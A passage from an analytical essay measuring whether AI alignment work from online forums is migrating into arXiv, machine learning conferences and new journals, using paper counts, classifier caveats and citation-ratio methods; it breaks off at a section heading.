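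The correction added 4,621 arXiv papers to the 707 that people had chosen. This changed the dataset from three forum posts for every paper to about five papers for every two posts. Whether alignment research in 2022 appeared to consist mainly of forum posts or arXiv papers therefore depended almost entirely on this one classifier.

An AUC of 0.75 is too low to settle that. If a section of arXiv has 50,000 papers and 1,000 of them are about alignment, a classifier that wrongly accepts 5% of the others would add 2,450 irrelevant papers, more than twice the number of alignment papers. Kirchner and colleagues checked that the classifier rejected papers on quantum physics, but that is a much easier test than rejecting ordinary AI research. They were probably right that the fall was spurious, since they could point to its cause, but the size of the corrected total is far less certain.

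A comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 EA Forum post, still cites the study for the claim that Alignment Forum posts had grown much faster than arXiv preprints. That claim matches the paper's first graph but not the later, corrected one.

### Since March 2022

Kirchner's team collected its data in March 2022, so the snapshot also misses the later growth in the field's workforce and in AI posts on LessWrong. According to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), posts about AI on the site rose sharply from April 2022. No core topic had made up more than 30% of LessWrong posts in 2021, but AI soon dominated the site.

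No one appears to have published yearly figures up to 2026 for the number of Alignment Forum posts, the number of active authors, or the share of posts that link to a preprint. The first two would be fairly easy to count, because the site lists posts by date with their authors.

Links to preprints are harder to interpret. A January 2025 LessWrong post about attribution-based parameter decomposition, an interpretability method, links to a page on Apollo Research's website. A program that searched only for arXiv addresses would miss this post, even if the linked page leads to a preprint.

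A study also needs the dates of both the post and the preprint to tell which way the work moved. Someone might write a post, develop it and put it on arXiv a year later, or a team might finish a preprint and then announce it on the forum. Both would raise the share of posts that link to preprints. Even with both dates, the date of the link is unreliable, because an author might edit an old post to add it.

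### The argument over moving

LessWrong users have argued for years about whether more forum work should go on arXiv. Supporters mostly argue that arXiv would bring the work more readers. Google Scholar indexes arXiv, and a machine learning researcher can cite a preprint with less risk of looking unserious than if they cited a forum post. When preparing evidence summaries for industry and government, one commenter almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar or a publication repository did not index. Some researchers also want outsiders to judge their work without first forming an opinion about LessWrong.

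The most concrete example is a paper on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people start aiming for it. The paper began as a forum post, and a co-author pushed to turn it into a preprint. It received seven citations in its first year and about 50 more after that, which is a lot for work that many academics would otherwise never have come across. However, we don't know how many citations the post would have received without the preprint. The same co-author later turned two other posts into preprints, and neither had any recorded citations when he described them.

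Opponents say forum publishing works better. A commenter who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called the wait for peer review an "insane slowdown", and pointed out that journal reviewers discuss a paper in private, while forum readers discuss it where everyone can learn from them.

This is a reasonable argument against journals but a weak one against arXiv, because a preprint doesn't have to wait for peer review and the author can leave the original post online with its comments. Authors are usually choosing whether to add a preprint to the post, not whether to replace it.

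The better objection is that writing a second version takes time that could go into research. Whether it's worth it depends on who the author wants to reach. Some machine learning researchers find papers easier to follow than LessWrong posts, while some forum readers find the posts easier. One commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who did not recognise the authors and could not connect the arguments closely enough to code or mathematics to judge them. To fix that, the authors would have had to rewrite the articles, not just post them on arXiv.

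Participants also disagreed about which kind of work lasts. One quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks amateurs lose their early lead over academics because they rely on informal conversation and agreement among a small group of enthusiasts. Another replied that Hanson's own blog posts had influenced far more people than his roughly 100 academic publications. If the same is true of some alignment researchers, a low migration rate need not mean their work has little influence.

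Krueger wanted funders to require grantees to produce work that outsiders can read and assess. A critic asked why this would help, since thousands of researchers already have funding on those terms. Krueger's side answered that those researchers aren't funded to do the right kind of work. If funders required preprints, the migration rate would jump, but some authors would only be meeting a condition of their grant. Finding out whether any academics had noticed the preprints would require data on co-authors and citations.

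### What a conversion costs

A few people have reported how much work it took to turn a post into a preprint.

| Original work | Extra work for the preprint |
|---|---|
| A post about why people work on agent foundations | 89 logged hours by one author and perhaps 20 to 60 by another |
| A post on Goodhart's law | About 100 hours, shared by several people |
| A series of posts from a modelling project that took at least 1,000 hours | A few dozen hours of editing, for a couple of thousand dollars |
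| A post on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns to generalise long after memorising its training data | About $200 for typesetting, before arXiv refused it |

The first case is the best documented because one author kept a time log. He thought the original post had taken less than 20 hours to write, although most of the reading and thinking came from an earlier project. The second author was surprised to find that the conversion took close to 150 hours, at least five times as long as writing the post.

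But much of that time went into improving the paper with new text, figures and citations, which the authors considered worthwhile. They were less happy about the time spent adopting a scholarly style and struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX, arXiv's preferred typesetting system. So some of the 150 hours went into further research, and we can't count them all as formatting time.

These reports predate AI tools that could do much of the work. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, an announcement on arXiv's blog, Boboris (2026) says that such tools now make parts of research faster and easier. Typesetting a finished post is probably one of those parts. If converting a post into a preprint now takes much less work, forum authors could produce more preprints than in 2022 without feeling any closer to academia.

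### Refusals

arXiv may reject a forum post even after it has been converted into a paper. The grokking post first went to arXiv as a simple PDF, and moderators rejected it as a blog post. Its author then paid for a properly typeset version, but they rejected that too, although one moderator had apparently liked the research. arXiv also rejected a long series on brain-like AI, so its author put it on OSF, another repository. He didn't know whether the problem was the layout, the casual tone or the subject.

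Others had no trouble. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv had never been delayed and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one. The Goodhart paper's co-author had submitted work without listing a university and recalled no difficulty. People who had a bad experience are more likely to report it in a comment thread, so we can't estimate a refusal rate from these stories.

One commenter's rule of thumb was that a post probably doesn't belong on arXiv if it took less than 300 hours of work. The Goodhart post took much less than that, at least in direct work, so the rule would have excluded one of the most successful conversions. The rule may still be good advice for a first project.

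Publication data don't include the submissions that arXiv rejects. If 30 of 100 forum authors submit a preprint and arXiv accepts 20 of them, the migration rate is 20%. If arXiv becomes stricter and accepts only 15, the rate falls to 15%, although just as many people tried to move. A survey could ask forum authors about rejected submissions, which would show how many tried to move as well as how many arXiv accepted.

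### How arXiv's rules shape the measure

arXiv's moderators, who are volunteers with advanced degrees in their fields, can decline work that lacks substantial research or doesn't look like scholarship. First-time submitters may also need an endorsement from someone who has already published there. When LessWrong users discussed this in 2022, an academic email address was often enough to avoid it. Getting onto arXiv was therefore easiest for forum authors who already had some connection to a university.

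Moderators can also move a paper to another section. One commenter advised forum authors to put conceptual work in cs.CY (computers and society) and most deep learning work in sections such as cs.LG (machine learning). Another recommended listing a paper in as few sections as possible, because each additional one brings more moderation. A search like Kirchner's, which looked for missing papers only in cs.AI, could have overlooked papers whose authors followed both pieces of advice.

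Since autumn 2025, arXiv has accepted computer science review articles and position papers (which argue for a view) only after peer review, a bigger obstacle for researchers who write conceptual papers. The Decoder reports that arXiv doesn't consider this a new rule, because it never officially accepted such papers and moderators had only allowed them at their discretion. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology.

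A forum theorist who proves a theorem can still submit it to arXiv as research, but someone who argues that a training method is likely to produce deceptive systems, without new experiments or proofs, may have to find a journal or conference to accept the paper first. Since conceptual work was already mostly on the forum, the rule could widen the gap between theorists and applied researchers on arXiv even if theorists become more interested in academic readers.

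arXiv has also become stricter about AI-generated text. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). A suspended author would look like someone who had stopped writing preprints.

### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363.

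Growth was much faster in cs.AI, the most relevant section here. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions there rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If alignment papers had kept a constant share of the section, their number would have risen sixfold too. A classifier with a constant error rate would also let in six times as many irrelevant papers. Almost any comparison of forum and arXiv totals over those two years would therefore suggest a rapid move to arXiv.

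Some of the growth comes from what arXiv calls "salami papers", parts of a single project that authors submit separately. These inflate a count of preprints, but they don't affect a migration rate based only on whether a person has written at least one.

For the same reason, the new limit should have little effect on that rate, since an author allowed 24 submissions a year can still submit one. It could greatly reduce the number of preprints per author, especially for people with a backlog. A forum author who wanted to convert 60 old posts into preprints would need two and a half years.

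The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. At two papers per person each month, a team of eight could submit 16. Forum authors often work alone, so prolific ones would reach the limit sooner than an equally productive university group.

The submission limit also rules out an idea raised more than once on LessWrong, which was for one person to convert the best forum posts into papers and submit them on their authors' behalf. That person could now submit only 24 a year. The authors could still submit the papers themselves, but each would need an account and possibly an endorsement.

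Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, points out that rejected papers also count toward the allowance. The two failed attempts to submit the grokking post would have used up a month's allowance if both had been made in the same month. This hurts a newcomer who doesn't yet know what moderators want more than a professor whose papers are always accepted. Avasthi objects that the pace of published science now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. If so, a count of preprints will partly reflect how much time moderators had to review them.

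The limit has not yet reduced total submissions. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, the first month under the new rule, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to tell whether the limit has slowed growth, and the total doesn't show how it has affected forum authors.

A study that continues past October 2026 should therefore report the share of forum authors with at least one preprint separately from the number of preprints they write. It should also search OSF and PhilPapers, a philosophy archive that one LessWrong commenter recommended for its milder moderation. Otherwise, it would wrongly count authors who posted there after arXiv turned them away as writing only for the forum.

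## Safety papers at machine learning conferences and in journals

Several reviewers, usually from the wider field of machine learning, have to approve a conference paper, while a preprint only has to pass arXiv's moderation. Conference papers are therefore better evidence that academic machine learning researchers accept safety research. They are not much better evidence of merging, because academics with no link to the forums could have written all of them.

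The most complete count of safety papers comes from the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset from 2026. It covers the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR (2019 to 2026), ICML (2019 to 2026) and NeurIPS (2019 to 2025).

### Counting papers at three conferences

The tracker used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read each paper's title and abstract and assign the paper to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The AI safety class covers work on misalignment and on the most advanced ("frontier") systems. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper.

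| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold. The conferences also grew, so safety's share of accepted papers rose less, about 25-fold.

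The last row is incomplete because the tracker doesn't yet include this year's NeurIPS, which runs from 6 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). This makes recent growth look slower than it was. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 papers, more than 40% of the tracker's total for that year, which leaves about 6,960 from ICLR and ICML. The tracker's makers say that the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so about 420 of those 6,960 were probably about safety. The number of safety papers at ICLR and ICML therefore rose about 2.4-fold in one year, while the table shows an increase of only a third. If NeurIPS 2026 is as large as last year's conference and has the same share of safety papers as the other two, the full total for 2026 will be about 1,440 safety papers.

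Simple mistakes by the classifier can't explain the rise. Even if all nine safety papers from 2019 were errors, the classifier would have wrongly accepted only 0.3% of that year's papers. At the same rate, it would have wrongly accepted about 40 papers in 2026, but it accepted 999.

Borderline papers are a bigger problem. The makers describe the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes as fuzzy. For example, the model has to separate interpretability, which counts as safety, from explainability, which doesn't, although both try to show why a model produced an answer. Authors can also change how they describe their work. If a team that studied "robustness" in 2019 does similar work in 2026 but mentions jailbreaks and misaligned models in the abstract, the count of safety papers rises. "Alignment" is now an ordinary word in machine learning. The NeurIPS 2026 call for teaching materials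 lists training and alignment techniques alongside new architectures and evaluation methods.

### How the tracker finds organisation-backed papers

The makers also compiled a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders to find out which were behind these papers, and searched for their names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgements. A language model then classified every match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. Papers with a verified affiliation or acknowledgement count as organisation-backed.

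The model also chose one lead organisation for each of these papers. A company counts as the lead only if its authors led the work, so one Google DeepMind researcher on a university team isn't enough. A fellowship such as MATS can count as the lead even if only the acknowledgements mention it.

This measures institutional support rather than forum membership. A professor who has never read LessWrong counts as organisation-backed if Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the research. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Someone who has posted on the Alignment Forum for years counts as an outsider if their paper had no such support.

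### From 5 of 9 to 150 of 954

| | 2019 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation-backed papers | 5 (56%) | 150 (16%) | 30-fold |
| Other safety papers | 4 (44%) | 804 (84%) | 201-fold |
| All safety papers checked | 9 | 954 | 106-fold |

Papers without a listed backer account for 800 of the 945 extra papers, or 85% of the growth.

The 2026 figures leave out 45 ICML papers whose titles changed so much before publication that the makers could not retrieve the full text. Including them would make little difference, since the organisation-backed share would be 15% if none had a listed backer and 19.5% if all did. The makers also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, for example because a paper credits a mentor deep in an appendix. Correcting for that would raise the share to about 17%.

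The starting share of 56% is much less certain because it comes from only nine papers, and is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 20% to 85%. Combining all the earlier years gives a better comparison. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with a full text are organisation-backed. Subtracting the 2026 papers leaves about 450 of 1,330 for 2019 to 2025, or a third. The share therefore still seems to have halved, from about a third to 16%.

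Oddly, the makers describe the share as "slightly shrinking", possibly because the 600 and the 150 use slightly different definitions of backing. In that case, the true fall would be smaller than it appears. They have released the data, so this is easy to check.

### Three explanations for the fall

University researchers may have taken up safety without help from the organisations that used to dominate it. Those organisations may have done as much safety work as before, or more, but been outnumbered. Or the classifier may count work as safety that people in those organisations would not consider part of their field.

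The organisations' papers rose from about 0.2% of everything the conferences accepted in 2019 to about 1.3% in 2026, so they have not withdrawn from conferences. Their share of safety research fell over the same period.

Safety organisations' conference output also grew much faster than their staff. In his 2025 growth analysis, Stephen McAleese estimates that the number of technical staff at these organisations grew by 21% a year, or almost fourfold over seven years. Organisation-backed papers increased 30-fold. The 2019 figure of five papers may be low partly by chance, but even if a typical year then would have produced 12, the increase would still be more than twelvefold. Organisations therefore seem to send far more work to conferences per employee than they used to. This is one of the better signs that their research is moving into academic venues, though some of the growth could come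 from funders supporting more university groups.

A broad definition of safety would explain the fall in the organisations' share only if loosely related work had grown faster than core safety work. If the definition were equally loose every year, the share could be too low throughout, but it wouldn't drop. The organisation-backed share in 2026 would match the earlier third if about 500 of the 804 other papers fell outside the field and earlier years needed no similar corrections.

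The mix of topics doesn't clearly support that. Adversarial robustness, which studies how to stop small changes to an input from fooling a model, is probably the topic closest to ordinary machine learning. It was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. But the second-largest topic over the whole period is alignment training, with 457 papers, and some forum researchers might see a method that makes a chatbot's answers more pleasing to users as product development.

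Someone could test this directly by using the seven-point scores to select the papers in which safety is most central and recalculating the organisation-backed share for those alone. If the share hardly fell among them, the classifier's definition would be the main explanation. If it fell as much as in the full set, outsiders would have taken up the central problems too.

For now, the most likely explanation is that academia has taken up the subject and outnumbered the older organisations, with the wide definition exaggerating the difference. But "academia" may include some of the community's own people. A former MATS fellow who returns to a doctorate and publishes without mentioning the programme is counted among the 804. A study could separate these people from established academics who changed subject by checking what each author published before their first safety paper. Ten earlier papers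 on computer vision, for example, would suggest an academic who changed subject rather than a student who started by reading the Alignment Forum.

Even if established academics wrote nearly all 804 papers, that wouldn't show that the two groups work together. A rise in papers co-written by members of both groups could simply reflect the larger number of academics.

### Leading a paper and joining one

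The tracker gives partial evidence of collaboration because it counts organisations in two ways.

| Organisation | Papers it led | Papers with any of its authors |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | – |
| Mila | 46 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | – | 74 |
| Anthropic | – | 51 |

Google DeepMind led 42 papers but had an author on 107, so on about 65 its employees had joined someone else's project. The makers take this as a sign of how often company researchers write with and mentor outside teams. However, the other authors might be university researchers, MATS fellows or people at another company. Only the papers with university researchers would be evidence of contact with academia, and even those would connect a university to a company rather than to a forum. Many DeepMind employees have no connection to alignment forums.

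Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, ranks near the top partly because the makers were deliberately lenient in choosing non-company leads. They credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. Under the same rule, DeepMind and Anthropic would have been credited with leading many more papers.

We also can't treat organisation-backed papers as the forum side and all the others as the academic side, because many of Mila's 46 papers, which make up about 8% of the organisation-backed total, are presumably ordinary university research. A more useful figure would be the share of organisation-backed papers that have at least one university author with no tie to a listed organisation. If that share has risen since 2019, the organisations are probably drawing in academics from outside their own networks. Someone could calculate it by starting with the tracker's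 list of papers and adding each author's affiliation and history.

### Topics that rarely reach the conferences

Six topics account for 2,061 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 89%: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people can't easily check.

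Several subjects that get a lot of attention on the forums are almost missing:

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations: theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Control: keeping a system safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Model organisms: models deliberately trained to misbehave so that people can study them | 5 |
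| AI welfare | 2 |

The contrast is greatest for theory. In their 2022 snapshot, Kirchner and colleagues found 988 items in the cluster they called alignment foundations, mostly from the Alignment Forum. The tracker has 27 papers on agent foundations from eight years of conferences. A post can be much shorter than a paper and the categories don't match exactly, but these differences could hardly explain such a large gap. The gap fits the complaint, which Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel also make, that abstract theory has no good academic venue.

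The numbers for control and model organisms are harder to interpret because the model used to classify the papers assigned each one a single topic. A paper about catching a dishonest model might belong to control, monitoring or scheming. Some of the 53 papers under monitoring could easily be about control. Control and model organisms are also fairly new subjects, so researchers have had less time to get papers through review.

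Much of this work reaches academics in other ways. The tracker covers papers accepted for the main conferences but not workshops, where researchers often present early results. NeurIPS had 63 workshops in 2025, 55 in San Diego and 8 in Mexico City. A forum author whose paper appeared at one of them would have talked to academics at the conference, but the tracker would not count the paper.

Informal meetings leave even less of a record. Organisers of a safety meet-up at ICLR expected at least 150 people from companies and university groups, after similar events at the three conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew 150 to 300. A meet-up of 200 people could start several collaborations, but we would only see those that led to a joint paper, probably a year or more later.

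### Why other counts of the field are so different

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts far more safety-related articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. In newer data for 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

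| Count | What it includes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Research Tracker | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2024 | 585 |
| ETO | English-language scholarly articles, 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |
| McAleese's growth analysis | Staff at listed safety organisations, 2025, in full-time equivalents | About 1,100 |

ETO counts almost 100 articles for every paper in the tracker, partly because it searches the whole scholarly literature rather than three conferences. It also deliberately defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This covers robustness, explainability, bias, testing and some work on how people interact with machines. An article testing whether a medical scanner still works on images from another hospital would probably count.

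ETO's definition is narrower than the forums' in other ways. It normally excludes research agendas and arguments about what ethical principles AI should follow. It is also less likely to include policy research, or papers that mainly reframe a problem or define questions for future work, as many influential forum posts do. Even if ETO added every LessWrong post to its database, its classifier might reject much of the theoretical work.

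To build the classifier, ETO had staff label a sample of articles, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict those labels. It kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time and used them to train the final model. ETO acknowledges false positives and treats all its totals as estimates.

Carnegie Mellon has the most articles in ETO's data, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Microsoft and IBM are among the leading companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten. McAleese's list of technical safety organisations covers largely different people, and includes no group at Tsinghua or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

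Growth rates differ just as much. ETO finds that American output rose 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the tracker's count rose from 9 to 370, or 41-fold. Differences in venues and countries explain some of the gap, but it also suggests that work on misalignment and frontier models grew much faster than the broad field around it. If the tracker had counted papers from across that field, its count would probably have grown more slowly.

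McAleese counts people, so his total isn't directly comparable with either. He estimated about 600 full-time technical staff in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university objected that this counts people "working at AI safety organizations" and leaves out many academics who work on safety but don't describe themselves that way. McAleese agreed. An employee of one listed centre said he had overcounted its staff, since perhaps only a quarter of the 25 worked on the relevant risks.

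A rough calculation supports the first commenter. The three conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025. If each had five authors, there would be 3,720 author places, about six for every technical employee on McAleese's list. Most of those places must have gone to people he didn't count.

The community on McAleese's list would account for a very small share of the tens of thousands of articles in ETO's database. The tracker suits a study of forums and academia better, but the study would still need to label the authors.

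### The Alignment Journal

*The Alignment Journal*, whose founders criticised existing venues, announced on 22 October that anyone could now submit a paper (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). That month, its website showed four papers under review, for which the journal had found three of the nine reviewers needed.

The founders want to bring together researchers from universities, leading AI companies and independent organisations. They considered starting a conference, the usual choice in machine learning, but decided that a yearly deadline would delay publication and encourage careless reviewing. They also wanted reviewers from neighbouring subjects, not just people who had submitted papers. If they succeed, a forum theorist's paper might go to a statistician or an economist who would not otherwise have seen it.

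The journal pays reviewers to attract such people. Under an early version of the scheme, a reviewer would receive $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review, and a further $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. Whoever wrote a public summary of the reviews would get another $300. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would therefore earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable, since producing a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000.

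They had already tried a cheaper scheme at ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series, where reviews cost about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. Payment could also deter some academics the journal hopes to reach. The founders worry that it might look untrustworthy to the wider academic community, and many government researchers and foreign students aren't allowed to accept it. Such reviewers could have the money donated to charity, though the founders admit this is a weaker incentive.

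The journal's editors come from both forum-based and academic research. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, the senior board includes Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who left a permanent post at the University of Melbourne for Timaeus, a safety organisation. Their biographies link to Alignment Forum profiles. There are no such links in the biographies of Andrew Saxe, a neuroscientist at University College London, and Benjamin Van Roy, an engineering professor at Stanford who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. The journal's funding and institutional support come mostly from the safety community. Its parent organisation also runs the PIBBSS fellowship and ILIAD, and a pooled fund for AI safety paid for the first year.

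One reader of the original announcement thought it was written for LessWrong, and pointed to phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". A member of the team replied that they weren't aiming at LessWrong and that this was "just how we tend to talk", but promised to use more conventional language. Academics who find forum writing strange would presumably notice the same thing.

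The journal's scope is narrow. It wants theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments whose importance doesn't depend on one model or dataset. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors will normally reject several kinds of work without review:

- benchmarks and datasets;
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory;
- interpretability results without a formal claim about what such findings can establish;
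- training techniques that lack a principled basis and are judged mainly by performance.

Many of the tracker's safety papers probably fall into one of these categories. Red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards, the topics where attacks and defences are most common, make up a third of its total. This somewhat supports the idea that the tracker's definition is wider than the community's, but the journal's scope is a poor guide to what counts as safety. Its founders chose to focus on theory because conferences serve theory badly, and plenty of experimental work by safety organisations would also fall outside that scope.

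Some forum writing won't fit the journal either. When a commenter asked about very speculative philosophy, one of the founders answered that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. The commenter then named several of their own pieces that probably couldn't go in a journal. The journal might therefore draw mathematical theorists into peer review while leaving more exploratory writers on the forums.

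Authors also have to post a preprint on arXiv or another recognised server before they submit. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow. Without these exceptions, the rule could have blocked conceptual papers, because arXiv now accepts computer science position papers only after peer review.

If the journal succeeds, it will complicate venue counts. Authors can't publish the same paper there and at a conference, although they can submit a much-expanded version of a conference paper. A tracker that covers only conferences would therefore miss theorists who move to the journal. A study that included the journal would show forum authors entering a peer-reviewed venue, but this wouldn't be evidence of merging if forum authors wrote, reviewed and read nearly all its papers.

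The journal may provide better evidence than most venues, because its founders plan to publish reviewers' names by default for accepted papers. A study could then count how often academics review forum authors' work and vice versa. Reviewing a paper is weaker contact than writing one together, but it usually means reading the paper closely, and co-authorship networks don't record it.

### A conference for safety and ethics

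The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founded in 2024, runs a conference that brings together work on AI safety and ethics. Its proceedings include Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide between the two fields. The conference could also put forum authors in contact with academics, since many ethics researchers work at universities. But a joint paper by a safety researcher and an ethicist who both work at universities would involve nobody from the forums. The tracker would miss any joint paper published there, because it covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

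## Who cites whom

Forum authors and academics can read each other's work without writing papers together or publishing in the same venues. Citations are the main public record of that reading. Unlike co-authorship, citation can be one-sided, since forum authors can cite academics who never cite them back.

### Reading the table in both directions

Suppose a corpus contains 200 forum works and 800 academic works. Each forum work cites five others in the corpus, and each academic work cites ten.

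| Citing group | Citations to forum works | Citations to academic works |
|---|---|---|
| Forum (1,000 citations) | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) |
| Academic (8,000 citations) | 240 (3%) | 7,760 (97%) |

Of the 9,000 citations, 640 (7%) cross between the groups, but forum authors direct 40% of their citations to academics, while academics direct only 3% of theirs to forum authors.

Part of the imbalance comes from the size of the groups, since there is four times as much academic work to cite. We can adjust for this by comparing each share with the one that random choice would produce:

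ratio = share of a group's citations that go to the target group / target group's share of all works

Academic work receives 40% of forum authors' citations, compared with 80% if they cited at random, a ratio of 0.5. Forum work receives 3% of academics' citations, compared with 20% at random, a ratio of 0.15. Both groups cite each other less than chance would predict, academics much more so. If only the first ratio rose over the years, forum authors would be citing more academic work without academics citing more of theirs, which fits absorption better than merging. An average of the two ratios would rise in either case, so it couldn't distinguish them.

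The ratios have different upper limits. Academics cite their own group at 1.21 times the random rate, which is close to the maximum of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Forum authors cite their own group at 3 times the random rate, and their maximum is 5.

Growth in the corpus also complicates the comparison. Suppose the corpus later contains 3,800 academic works and still only 200 from the forum, and forum authors now give 60% of their citations to academics. They are reading more academic work. But they still give 40% of their citations to the 5% of works that come from the forum, so they now cite their own group at 8 times the random rate, up from 3 times. A study should report both the shares and this ratio, because the shares alone would suggest that forum authors are becoming less insular, and the ratio alone would suggest the opposite.

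Random choice is also a crude benchmark because it gives a two-page post the same chance of being cited as a major paper. Each group's share of all citations received could be used instead. Forum works receive 840 of the 9,000 citations, or 9.3%, so academics would cite them at 3% / 9.3% = 0.32 times the expected rate instead of 0.15. However, academics make most of the citations, so their low rate of citing forum works also lowers this benchmark.

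No published study appears to fill in such a table for forums and academia.

### What a citation can mean

An author may cite a work because they used its method, because reviewers expect to see it, or because they think it is wrong. All of these citations count equally in the table.

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish citations that reflect real influence from those that only acknowledge earlier work. They studied interpretability and analysis research within natural language processing (NLP). They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers by starting with two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and following citations in both directions. They also read 556 papers. Many new methods drew heavily on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers from outside the subfield cited such findings "without being driven by them".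 If the same is true of academics who cite forum posts, a rising citation count would exaggerate the posts' influence on their research.

Detecting criticism automatically is harder. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used phrases in papers to identify cases where one paper disputes another. Human checkers fully accepted only 63% of a small sample of these labels. Phrases such as "in contrast to" usually introduced a different method rather than a disagreement.

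Neither of the two co-authorship studies of AI safety used citations, in one case because it is hard to adjust for a paper's age. Mosbach and colleagues partly solve this problem with the Citation Success Index, the chance that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year. For 2023, an interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper. But AI safety moves so fast that a January paper still has a big advantage over a December one. The index also compares citation totals, so it doesn't show who cites whom. For the two-by-two table, it would be better to calculate the expected shares separately for each year, using only works that already existed and so could have been cited.

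### Safety and ethics papers that never mention each other

In the nearest precedent, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured references between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are all the papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work, which they extended with papers from 35 research organisations and some individual researchers.

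A language model, GPT-6 Luna, classified each safety and ethics paper by whether it made any reference to the other field or its literature. By this measure, 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers made no such reference.

The model also gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for engagement (how directly it addresses the other field's positions) and one for integration (how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 1 and 2 as low, which gives four categories that combine low or high engagement with low or high integration. The counts below leave out 19 papers with no full text online.

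| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

Disengagement therefore accounts for 95.4% of papers. The scores don't measure intent, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields. An engineer who has never had a reason to mention ethics in a paper about noisy data gets the same label as someone who avoids the subject on purpose. Papers that cite the other field only in passing also count as disengaged, and these make up 34% of safety papers and 21% of ethics papers.

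There is no comparison with other pairs of fields either. Computer vision papers probably seldom discuss robotics researchers' positions at length, but few people would call the two fields divided for that reason.

### How far to trust the scores

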